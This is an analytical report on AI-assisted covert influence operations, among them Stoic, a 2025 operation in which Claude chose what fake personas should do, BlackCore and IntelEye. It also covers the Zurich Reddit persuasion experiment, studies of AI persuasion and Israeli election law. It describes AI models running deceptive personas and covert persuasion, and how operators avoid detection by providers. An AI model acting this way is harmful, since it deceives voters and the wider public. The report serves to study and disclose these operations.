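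According to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, Stoic used OpenAI's models to generate articles and comments, which then appeared on Instagram, Facebook, X and the operation's own websites. Stoic could also specify an age, gender and location and get back a made-up commenter with a short biography, according to *OpenAI and Meta push back against covert influence ops*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai.

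OpenAI did not report that a model chose which posts to answer or published anything. Staff may have done both by hand, or an ordinary program may have done the publishing. Stoic also managed its accounts carelessly. Quartz quotes OpenAI's finding that two or more accounts with the same profile picture would sometimes reply to the same post, a mistake that a better language model would not have fixed.

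Meta reported the same week that it had removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and a group. About 2,000 accounts followed the Instagram profiles and about 500 followed the Pages. That is fewer than five followers per fake account, and some of those followers may also have been fake. OpenAI chose the name "Zero Zeno" partly for Zeno, the founder of Stoic philosophy, and partly for the low engagement.

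Neither company named a client. In June 2024 The New York Times reported, citing officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a campaign from Stoic to win American support for the war in Gaza, and had set aside about $2 million for the campaign. The ministry denied involvement and any connection to Stoic.

The evidence against Stoic is stronger than the evidence against the ministry, because OpenAI and Meta could each see Stoic's activity on their own systems but not who paid for it. The claim that the ministry paid Stoic depends on the newspaper's sources, with some support from documents. Even if the claim is right, the ministry probably didn't pay for everything Stoic did, since it had no obvious reason to attack the BJP or promote an Israeli trade union federation.

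### The operation that asked Claude what to do

A year later, a commercial operation was using a language model to make decisions as well as to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes this "influence-as-a-service" operation, which ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Anthropic thought the political messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025) describes the operators as unknown.

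Each account had a persona with a particular political leaning. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, depending on what the client wanted. It wrote any comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

Simple bots are often recognizable because they react to every post that contains a keyword. The option to ignore a post matters because a persona that skips most posts and occasionally likes something harmless is harder to tell from a person.

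People still found the clients, set the political aims and built the system around the model. Anthropic calls this kind of operation "semi-autonomous". Anthropic does not explain how the operators obtained the accounts. A separate program presumably carried out Claude's decisions on the platforms.

The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, which shows how active they were but is little evidence that they persuaded anyone. None of the content went viral, but that was not necessarily a failure, because the operators aimed for long-term engagement and promoted fairly moderate views. A persona that spends months agreeing with people may be more useful to a client than one that gets banned after a single popular post.

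Anthropic found the operation by analysing the requests. A single request for advice on whether an invented person should like a post is easy to overlook, so Anthropic used tools that group large numbers of conversations by subject. It also used hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries. These methods reveal patterns spread over thousands of small requests. Anthropic then banned the operators.

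### BlackCore

The French agency Viginum investigated the company BlackCore after a smear campaign against the left-wing party France Unbowed. BlackCore may have run the Israeli network in Meta's 2026 report. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, discussed the case with the French think tank IRIS (2026) as one of four foreign interference campaigns around the March 2026 municipal elections.

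Viginum's technical report of 11 June 2026 calls the campaign "Rokh Solis". The operators built websites and social media pages that accused the party's candidates of serious crimes or attacked their positions on Gaza. They also invented a group that claimed to help Muslims choose candidates, and a Catholic movement that then warned the public about it.

#### Software and people

On a demonstration site, BlackCore claimed to have 1,600 personas on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Viginum counted 225 in the Facebook clusters it could examine, about 14 per cent of the number BlackCore advertised: 138 accounts that commented on the French campaign's three main pages, 39 that spread its material in groups, and 48 in the Angolan cluster. The count is probably too low, because most of the personas at the centre of the French campaign disappeared soon after Le Monde exposed part of it on 9 March.

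Viginum also found login pages for several tools on servers linked to BlackCore. One tool appears to have generated and managed data for personas. Another used a language model to generate keywords related to a topic, then automatically searched for matching Facebook groups. This would have helped the operators, whose accounts joined French political groups in September 2025, months before the smears began. In February 2026 the accounts joined groups for Muslims in Marseille and Arabs in Toulouse, two of the cities where the campaign was attacking candidates.

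The timing of the comments suggests fairly crude automation. Under one video, nine of the 18 comments still visible appeared at exactly 12:40 on 21 February. On 6 March, at least 21 accounts posted the same link under a candidate's post between 00:01 and 00:02. A script working through a list of accounts explains this better than an AI agent, which could have spread the comments over a day and varied the wording. Viginum does not report any agents.

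In fact, the operators did a lot by hand, or paid others to do it:

- Someone put up leaflets in Marseille with a QR code that led to one of the fake sites. Viginum matched five of the places from photographs.
- Someone using the name "paullussac" hired freelancers on the website Fiverr for a logo, a website and AI-generated videos. The videos seem to have been for audiences in Togo or Gabon.
- The operators paid a press-release service to place an article about a fake site on real ones, including that of the Associated Press.
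- They misspelled a candidate's surname as "Delgou" in the contact details of a page about the candidate, and apparently uploaded a screenshot of their own desktop by mistake.

#### Scotland

The comments in Scotland are the best evidence of model-written text. Viginum identified at least 256 accounts that left 1,400 comments in English, mostly under posts by First Minister John Swinney, the Scottish National Party and the Scottish government. The comments came in four waves between 6 January and 8 May 2026. Viginum concluded that a language model generated these comments, but did not identify the model.

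Each account wrote only five or six of these comments in four months. The accounts mostly promoted lifestyle content and cryptocurrencies. They look like a general-purpose network that an operator could use for political work when hired to do so.

#### Reach

The French campaign had very little reach. A page that impersonated a child protection charity had 1,900 followers that showed signs of being fake, and its posts accusing a candidate got no reactions. On X, 403 of the 416 followers of another fake persona had opened their accounts on the same day. Four days later the persona had 13 followers left, probably because X had suspended the rest. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, also describes the campaign's overall reach as limited.

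The fake Catholic movement's account looks like an exception, with 112,500 followers on TikTok. But the account had previously published anti-Muslim videos in English, apparently under the name "Ireland Real News", and only switched to French politics after changing its name in August 2025. Many of those followers may not read French. This is a good reason to distrust follower counts for any operation that reuses or buys accounts.

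#### How firm the link is

Viginum says BlackCore was probably the source of the French campaign, but that it cannot yet define the operators' exact role. It found no sign that BlackCore was a registered company. BlackCore's servers had links to several other Israeli technology businesses whose role is unclear.

The evidence for France is that some of the accounts that had spread the smears later liked posts by the Angolan cluster, and that a BlackCore web address referred to work in Angola. The evidence for Scotland is less direct. The accounts that commented on Swinney had also promoted a fake Palestinian charity. The charity's website shared a mail server with a site that hosted persona tools, and that site shared a server address with BlackCore. Each step is plausible, but an outside contractor with several customers could produce the same pattern.

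Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, told a press conference that the agency could not identify who had ordered the French campaign (Stargardter, 2026, Reuters).

### Whether the agents were new

The table compares the four businesses with two descriptions of the 2026 campaigns, one from the US officials and one from Sellek of IntelEye.

| Case | Making accounts | Writing | Choosing when to act | Posting |
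|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Jorge, 2022 | Software | Software, from an operator's keywords | Probably people | Software |
| Stoic, 2024 | Model invented personas; registration unclear | Model | Probably people | Unclear |
| Operation on Claude, 2025 | Model invented personas; registration unclear | Model | Model | Probably a separate program |
| BlackCore, 2025–26 | Persona tool; operators also renamed old accounts | Model for many comments, people for some material | People, with a tool that found groups | Scripts, at least in part |
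| 2026 campaigns, according to US officials | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| IntelEye, according to Sellek | Bought | Agents | Agents | Agents |

Each stage existed before 2026. AIMS could make profiles and post from them in 2022, Stoic had a model write its comments by 2024, and the operation that used Claude let the model make the decisions in 2025. The officials described the combination as new, and none of the four earlier cases clearly matches it.

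The operation on Claude comes closest to the 2026 agents. The model chose the action, and if a program then carried it out without asking a person, the system was already an AI agent in the ordinary sense. The 2026 agents would then differ only in also opening accounts, which is a real technical step, and in running on Chinese models, which matters for oversight but is not a new way to run a campaign.

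Chinese models had also appeared in this business before. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seemed to be building influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. At least a year before the Times article, GoLaxy had used DeepSeek's open model, among other tools, to create fake personas. The documents are better evidence of what the company was building than of what it did on real platforms, so they don't refute the officials.

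The officials' claim holds up as worded. Frenkel and colleagues wrote that this was "one of the first times" that agents "backed by Chinese models" had handled every stage. Both qualifications are necessary. A reader could reasonably cite the 2025 operation as a close precedent if the claim were not limited to Chinese models, and investigators have no way of knowing whether anyone had done it before.

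If IntelEye bought its accounts, as Sellek said, it is a poor example of a new kind of operation. The Claude operation had done much the same a year earlier with about a tenth as many accounts.

### What investigators lose without a model provider

Outsiders exposed each of these operations in a different way. Reporters went undercover to expose Team Jorge. OpenAI identified Stoic from requests to its models, and Meta did so from accounts on its platforms. Anthropic found the 2025 Claude operation through its own records, while journalists and Viginum pieced together BlackCore's activities from public posts and badly hidden servers. When operators run a downloaded model on their own machines, the model's developer can't see their requests, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods don't work, though Meta can still examine accounts on its platforms.

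The biggest loss is evidence of intent. A platform can see that an account liked a post, but a model provider may see the instruction to like it, the persona's invented biography and the political aim. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a team that uploaded a report on its own strategy to ChatGPT. The team was probably at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients. The uploaded report covered how to influence public opinion and how to set up accounts that platforms would not detect, which the finished posts would not have revealed.

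Such records are also the best evidence of how autonomous an operation was. To an outsider, a comment posted by an agent looks the same as one that a model wrote and a person pasted in. Anthropic could report that Claude made the decisions because they appeared in Claude's answers. Viginum had to infer automation in France from timestamps, and careful operators can disguise their timing by adding random delays. For campaigns run on downloaded models, outsiders must depend much more on leaks, insiders and confessions such as Sellek's.

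An AI provider can also ban an operator without waiting for the platforms, but the operator can then open another account, go to a competitor or download a model. The ban slows the operator down and may lower the quality of its comments, but it doesn't remove the fake accounts. Meta and the other platforms still have to do that, and they can do it without knowing which model wrote the comments.

AI providers do not detect every campaign that uses their models. Viginum found that BlackCore's suspected operators had made images with Google's Gemini, because a file name contained the words "Gemini_Generated_Image". Part of the campaign therefore passed through Google's servers, but a newspaper and a government agency made it public. Google may have noticed and not disclosed it, or the requests may have looked like ordinary requests for a logo.

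The sophistication of an operation used to help investigators narrow down who was behind it, since only a few groups could run a complicated one. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because AI now gives small groups abilities that once required many specialists. If that is right, AI providers' records become more useful for identifying operators, even as downloaded models make it easier for operators to avoid leaving such records.

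Investigators are least likely to discover a campaign that runs on a private copy of a model, particularly if the campaign is small and competent. Other campaigns may therefore have gone undetected before the crude ones in the Times article were caught.

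## Covert AI accounts as research and IntelEye's defence

IntelEye calls its fake accounts defensive research, so it is fair to compare them with a research project that used much the same method. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-written accounts on the discussion site Reddit to test whether language models could change people's minds. The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. The dispute that followed made it fairly clear what researchers owe to the people they experiment on.

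### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The team chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of who persuaded whom.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, describes the procedure. Software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing recent news and assigned each one at random to one of three methods. Models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

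| Method | What the models had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | Training on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | – | 3% | 2–3% |

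Even the weakest method did about three times as well as the average human comment, but the comparison probably overstates how persuasive the models were. The team answered 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 because people had since deleted the rest, and the deleted posts may have differed from those that stayed up. The human baseline includes many hasty replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. Users also give up nothing when they award a delta.

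The personal guesses about posters made no measurable difference, even though they were the most intrusive part of the experiment. To make them, a model read up to 100 of each poster's earlier posts and comments.

The accounts also used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counts more than 1,700 comments and quotes several. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The team said it had checked every comment for harmful content, so it evidently did not consider a false story of sexual abuse harmful.

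According to the draft, nobody on the forum ever suggested that AI had written the comments. But 404 Media's coverage, as reposted on the site Administrata, says that Reddit's automated spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owner. The filters may have reacted to ordinary signs of spam rather than to AI writing.

#### Ethics review and reactions

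The team had ethics approval. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international news service, reports that a researcher presented the project to a university ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and that it was the only one with AI bots. Retraction Watch, which covers problems in scientific research, later learned that the committee had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow.

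The moderators describe a further problem in *META* (2025), their announcement to the forum, which the AI Incident Database has archived. They write that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the team then switched to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as its ethics approval required. It apologised for violating the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it, and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

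The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. At first it defended publication, saying the project had produced "important insights" and the risks were minimal. After the public reaction, the researchers decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to a university spokesperson quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, 404 Media reported.

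Other researchers were also critical. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about the forum, since people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part. But Gilbert does not oppose experiments on online communities in general, and wrote *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* with two colleagues.

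### What separates research from a campaign

The complaints about Zurich suggest six questions for anyone who describes covert accounts as research.

- **Did a written plan exist beforehand?** A dated plan fixes the purpose before anyone knows whether the accounts will become public. The Zurich team filed its plan with a public registry.
- **Did anyone independent review the plan?** People who want an answer badly are poor judges of what they may do to get it.
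- **Did the people involved consent, or did the test run in a closed environment?** Either would have avoided deceiving strangers.
- **Did the operators limit the harm?** *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) has a good example of a written limit. In that experiment, the instructions told AI agents not to manipulate or deceive participants, for instance by inventing a celebrity's opinion.
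- **Did they tell the people affected afterwards?** Someone who learns that a comment came from a bot can reconsider it.
- **Did they publish the results?** Findings that nobody else sees can improve only the company's own products.

The table applies these questions to both cases.

| Question | Zurich | IntelEye |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Yes, but the team later departed from what the committee had authorised | Not public |
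| Independent review | Yes | Not public |
| Consent or closed environment | No | No |
| Harm limits | Yes, but weak | Not public |
| Disclosure afterwards | Yes, through the moderators | No |
| Published results | No, only a draft | No |

The last two answers for IntelEye are "no" because a notice to users or a set of results would be visible if it existed. Sellek acknowledged the accounts in an interview with the Times, but that is a poor substitute for telling the people who received the comments.

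IntelEye could still support its claim that the accounts were research by producing a dated plan, instructions that limited what the agents could write, or a report on how to detect them. But the Zurich team could answer "yes" to more of these questions and still faced a warning and legal threats. Showing that the accounts were research would explain why IntelEye ran them, but it would not make deceiving the public acceptable.

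### The arguments over IntelEye's explanation

IntelEye's line of work is a good reason to take its explanation seriously. Anyone building a tool to detect fake accounts needs examples known to be fake, and it is hard to be certain about other people's accounts. A company that runs its own bots knows which accounts are fake and what each one did. However, the same data would be just as useful to a company that wanted to sell fake accounts, because it shows which behaviour gets an account caught.

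Sellek judged the agents by engagement, which also fits a campaign slightly better than research. Clients pay for engagement, while someone studying detection would mainly want to know how long the accounts survived and what gave them away. However, a researcher might also measure engagement to find out how dangerous the misuse would be.

The company's stated purpose is weaker evidence than its business, because a company that had run a campaign for a client would also have good reason to claim that purpose.

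On the other side, the accounts were live and real people read them. IntelEye could answer that an artificial test can't show whether Facebook or TikTok would catch the agents. This is true, and it is the best argument for using real platforms, but it doesn't explain the scale. The Zurich team needed 34 accounts and posted fewer comments in four months than IntelEye's thousand working accounts would have posted in one day at two comments each.

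Running the test during an election is harder to defend, though a company could argue that a realistic test needs one because elections are when people misuse these tools. Agents that argued about football or restaurants would have faced the same detection systems, with much less at stake if something went wrong. Voters also can't take back a vote after learning that some of the discussion was fake.

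IntelEye is also not known to have warned anyone in advance. The Zurich team argued that telling users would spoil the test, and IntelEye could say the same. Security testers already avoid this problem. When a company hires them to break into its network, a senior manager gives written permission without telling the staff who should notice the break-in. IntelEye could have asked a few people at Meta for similar permission. Meta told the Times that it had detected and removed most of the accounts, which suggests that it had not agreed to a test.

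Research is therefore a plausible motive, but IntelEye has not shown that it did the things that normally make a test research.

### Why posts on both sides do not settle intent

IntelEye's accounts posted both for and against Netanyahu, but this does not rule out an attempt to influence people. In the Zurich experiment, the accounts argued against whatever opinion each poster held, so they took opposite sides in different discussions. Taken together, their comments might have shown no political leaning, even though every comment was meant to change somebody's mind.

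A balance between the two sides is evidence only of the overall direction of the posts, and reveals little about who saw them. Suppose 500 accounts praised Netanyahu under posts popular with undecided voters, while 500 attacked him under posts whose readers already agreed with the attacks. The numbers would be even, but any effect would favour Netanyahu.

Posting on only one side would not have proved a campaign either, because a researcher could use a single message to keep a test simple. It would be more useful to know how IntelEye chose each account's side. Researchers usually assign sides at random in an experiment, as the Zurich team did with its three methods, whereas people running a campaign would match the message to the audience. IntelEye's records should show which it did.

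### How to run the test without deceiving strangers

Much of the research into misuse and detection that Sellek described doesn't require the public.

A company can test on its own computers whether a model will write political manipulation on request, since only the testers have to read the output. The people a model talks to can also be simulated. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), for example, had language models debate simulated users over the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire. Each simulated user had a political orientation, a level of competence and a style of argument. In one version, the user chose the position that suited its politics and defended it over five turns. Another version separated the position from the user's politics, so the researchers could tell which of the two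 affected the model. The study also used archived debates between real people.

This method can cover thousands of combinations without misleading anyone. Its main weakness is that it measures how models respond to arguments, and people may respond differently.

Researchers can recruit volunteers to study people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the harm. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused. The study comes close to the question Sellek described, including the part about safeguards, and its participants had at least agreed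 to take part.

Researchers can even test a bot that poses as a person this way. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment on immigration in which some participants talked to a chatbot that claimed to be human and others to one that said it was AI. This still involves deception, but the participants had signed up for a study, and the researchers contacted them again five weeks later.

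Researchers need a live platform only to test whether platforms catch the agents, and they could run that test with the platform's permission. The agents could reply to each other's posts in a private group, where no voter would see them.

### Whether hidden AI persuasion works

The best evidence on covert persuasion over a long period comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

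Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The hidden version depended on people mentioning the policy, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

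Hidden influence can work better when people have come to the AI for help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a free book using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the agent tried to persuade people to pick those books, they did so nearly three times as often. But most people care much less about which free book they get than about who governs them, so this is weak evidence about elections.

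Open persuasion is effective under the right conditions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study of 572 people, neither an AI nor a human adviser changed how much participants gave away from a possible £97 prize. This may be because a fundraiser pushes for a donation, while an adviser only helps with the decision.

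Results outside experiments are much less impressive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2026 American campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted.

### Why a chatbot is a poor guide to bot comments

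Most of these experiments measured conversations, whereas IntelEye's agents left comments. The most obvious difference is that someone scrolling through Facebook can easily skip a comment. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, meaning participants have to read the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them once they are listening.

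A conversation can also respond to a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a single AI-written message, depending on the model. The advantage was about 3 to 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that the single messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. So a written message can have an effect if people read it.

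Length matters too, but mainly because longer answers have room for more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that trained human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, found that roughly halving the length of the AI's replies kept most of their effect, while removing evidence and reasoned argument greatly weakened it. A short comment might therefore persuade someone if it contains one good fact, but probably not if it only cheers or insults a politician.

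A bot may be less persuasive when it pretends to be human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which all participants talked to a language model but some believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. IntelEye's agents posed as ordinary users, so they would not have had this advantage.

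The Zurich results are closer to IntelEye's case because they involve public comments under false identities. But the people on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, while people arguing about Netanyahu on Facebook generally had not, so the success rate of 17 or 18 per cent on r/changemyview does not show how well the same comments would work elsewhere.

Even if no single bot comment convinces anybody, readers who see many of them may keep quiet or assume that most voters disagree with their views. None of these experiments measured that effect. Researchers could test it by showing volunteers copies of the same discussion with different numbers of bot comments, then asking what they think most people believe.

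## The reaction in Israel and the rules that applied

The Times published its article 39 days before Israel's general election of 27 October 2026. *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026), an Al Jazeera article that the Dominican Republic Post republished, reported that polls shortly before the vote showed a virtual tie between Prime Minister Netanyahu's bloc and the opposition, led by the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot. Even a small effect on voters could have mattered, but nobody has shown that IntelEye's accounts had any.

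### Warnings about foreign states

Israelis had already heard many warnings about online manipulation, but mostly about foreign governments. In July 2026 the State Comptroller of Israel (2026), who audits the government, published a report on foreign influence online that treated Iran as the main threat. *Fake Israelis, real danger*, a magazine article by Feuer (2026) for Ynet's English site, quotes the comptroller's finding that Israel's preparations were "fundamentally deficient". The comptroller wanted a national policy and a single government body in charge of the problem.

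The same month, Israeli media attributed a similar warning to David Zini, head of the domestic security agency Shin Bet. According to the Hebrew version of Feuer's article, Zini reportedly said Iran, Russia and China were trying to disrupt the election, and ranked this as the agency's second-biggest worry after very large terrorist attacks.

Feuer was also the first to describe a report by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute on foreign networks of fake Israeli accounts. Most of the networks attacked the right-wing government. They also spread distrust of the police and the Central Elections Committee, and encouraged Israelis to emigrate. One fake account, "Rebecca Elia", claimed to be a 34-year-old football fan who had gone to school in Tel Aviv. It had 45 Facebook friends in common with Feuer, including journalists, so its posts could reach people who would probably ignore a stranger.

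These warnings did not cover IntelEye, because the comptroller defined foreign influence as covert action by a foreign actor and IntelEye is Israeli. Turgeman (2026), in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears*, writes that the Shin Bet tracked foreign operations while the police looked for people running campaigns inside Israel. Any investigation of IntelEye would therefore have fallen to the police.

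### Who responded to the Times article

Israeli news outlets retold the Times article within two days, but several did not treat the story as election news. Ynet filed Adelson's longer article under world news, and it opened with American fears about the US midterms. The Jerusalem Post put the story under business and innovation. People and Computers had a section for the 2026 election but filed Fialkov's article under artificial intelligence.

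A limited search on 6 December 2026 found no official response to IntelEye: no statement from the Central Elections Committee, the police or a regulator, and no inquiry or lawsuit. Published coverage also records no reaction from parties, Knesset members, civil society groups or the technology industry. The search did not focus on the weeks after the vote, so it is weak evidence about that period.

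The police also had reasons not to pursue IntelEye. By late October, their intelligence unit, Matzpen, had been monitoring the internet for six months, including the summer, when IntelEye's accounts were active. Turgeman describes domestic groups that flood posts with favourable or hostile comments, much as IntelEye's agents did. But the police admitted that they could identify only a small share of the people involved, and said that stopping the activity mattered more than prosecuting everyone behind it. IntelEye's operator was already known, and Meta had already removed most of the accounts.

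On 25 October the police announced that Matzpen had got two networks removed from X and Facebook. The networks were probably not IntelEye's, given Meta's earlier removals.

### New reporting on other fake accounts

Israeli journalists and researchers published new reporting on fake accounts before the vote, but it was about other operators. On 28 September, *Ben-Gvir's secret online army* (Ettinger, 2026) reported FakeReporter's finding that more than 100 fake profiles were promoting Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party of National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir. The profiles had AI-generated pictures and attacked the party's allies as well as its rivals. FakeReporter linked them to the office of the party's campaign manager because they were all connected to a few of the campaign's genuine accounts.

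FakeReporter also suspected that AI was operating the profiles because their comments were so uniform. Uniformity is weaker evidence, since a person pasting from a prepared list would also produce it. Still, an important difference from the IntelEye case is that this allegation names a political beneficiary and describes a connection to its campaign.

According to the Al Jazeera article, the newspaper Haaretz reported on 22 October that dozens of bots built to undermine the Iranian government were now promoting Netanyahu's party, Likud. The same day, *In the Crosshairs: Sohlberg*, a Ynet column (Karni, 2026), described a campaign that accused the elections committee and its chairman, Supreme Court justice Noam Sohlberg, of bias against the right. FakeReporter had studied thousands of government supporters' accounts and concluded that conditions were right for claims of a stolen election.

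During the campaign, the committee restricted Likud's use of an app that tracks who has voted, and Sohlberg ordered Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich to delete an AI-generated video, as Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) reports. In both cases, the committee could give an order to a party or politician. IntelEye had no known political client, which also matters for most of the rules it might have broken.

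### Which rules could apply

The table lists the main rules. The last column assumes that IntelEye had no political client, as its explanation implies.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What someone would have to prove | Does it cover IntelEye? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melcer's 2019 ruling on anonymous propaganda | Parties and candidates | That a party or candidate paid for or requested the posts | No |
| Section 2A1 of the 1959 propaganda law | Political bodies and those acting for them; publishers of paid propaganda | That unsigned propaganda came from one of them, or that someone paid for its publication, in the last 90 days before the vote | Probably not |
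| Section 13 of the same law | People campaigning on behalf of a party or in its favour | That the posts interfered unfairly with a rival's campaign | Possibly |
| Section 2A2 of the same law, new in 2026 | Publishers of campaign material | That an unlabelled image, recording or video was a deepfake | Probably not, for written comments |
| Section 3 of the Computers Law | Anyone | That the accounts gave false information about who was behind them | Possibly |
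| Section 441 of the Penal Code | Anyone | That an account posed as a real person in order to deceive | Only if accounts used real people's identities |
| Platform terms | Account holders | Enough to satisfy the platform | Yes |

### The ban on anonymous propaganda

The Elections (Modes of Propaganda) Law of 1959 forbids anonymous election advertising. Hanan Melcer, who held Sohlberg's post in 2019, later explained at Harvard Law School that it was unclear that year whether the ban applied online. A bill to settle the question had stalled, and Likud refused to sign a voluntary agreement between the parties.

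On 27 February 2019, Melcer banned anonymous election ads on all platforms, including ads from abroad, starting 1 March, according to The Times of Israel's *Election judge bars anonymous internet ads despite Likud objection* (2019). The parties were responsible for complying, not Facebook or Twitter. Calcalist's *Israel Prohibits Anonymous Online Political Content Ahead of April Election* adds that the ruling covered posts, comments and shares that a party or candidate had paid for or solicited. A bot's comment could therefore break the rule, but only if someone could connect it to a party or candidate.

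Within weeks, that connection proved hard to establish. Yediot Aharonot and The New York Times reported on a network of fake accounts that supported Likud, and the rival Blue and White party asked Melcer to act. Israel National News reported that Melcer rejected the petition because nobody had proved that the accounts acted with Likud's guidance and knowledge, although he found it curious that some tweets seemed to anticipate events before the press reported them. A case against IntelEye under this rule would be weaker, because its accounts posted both for and against Netanyahu and no party has been accused of hiring it.

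Justice Uzi Vogelman, who chaired the committee after Melcer, extended the duty to paid content, according to *Attention Facebook and Outbrain* by the Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem. In 2022 the Knesset added a version of the ban to the 1959 law as section 2A1. In an opinion for the Knesset, the Israel Democracy Institute (2026) explained that an election ad has to identify its publisher if it comes from a contestant, a body linked to a party, a "body active in elections" or anyone acting for them. The duty also covers election propaganda that someone has paid to have published. Breaking it can bring up to six months in prison or a fine.

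Each part of that definition raises a problem for a case against IntelEye:

- **Timing.** The duty applied during the 90 days before the vote, which began on 29 July. Comments from June and most of July would fall outside it, and IntelEye has not published its dates.
- **A political body.** No evidence shows that IntelEye acted for a party or candidate. "Body active in elections" sounds broad enough to include a company whose accounts argue about the prime minister, but IntelEye would answer that it was studying the technology and not trying to affect the vote.
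- **Payment.** IntelEye paid for accounts, which is probably different from paying someone to publish propaganda. If a customer paid IntelEye for the comments, the duty could apply even if the customer was not a party.

### The changes made and proposed for 2026

Section 13 of the 1959 law also forbids propaganda "on behalf of, or in favor of" one party if it interferes unfairly with another party's propaganda. As worded, the section could apply to a company with no client, because someone can post in favour of a party without working for it.

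Sohlberg applied section 13 in 2026 to a doctored image that Likud had published of the former prime minister Naftali Bennett with another opposition leader, Yair Lapid. The image suggested cooperation with Arab parties that had never taken place. According to *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, a summary by the law firm S. Horowitz, nobody had proved that Likud used AI, but Sohlberg ordered the image's removal because it looked authentic and could deceive voters. He refused to order a correction, partly because the petition had come a week late. A petitioner would need IntelEye's comments to make a similar argument, and nobody has published them. An order to remove them would also have achieved little after Meta's removals.

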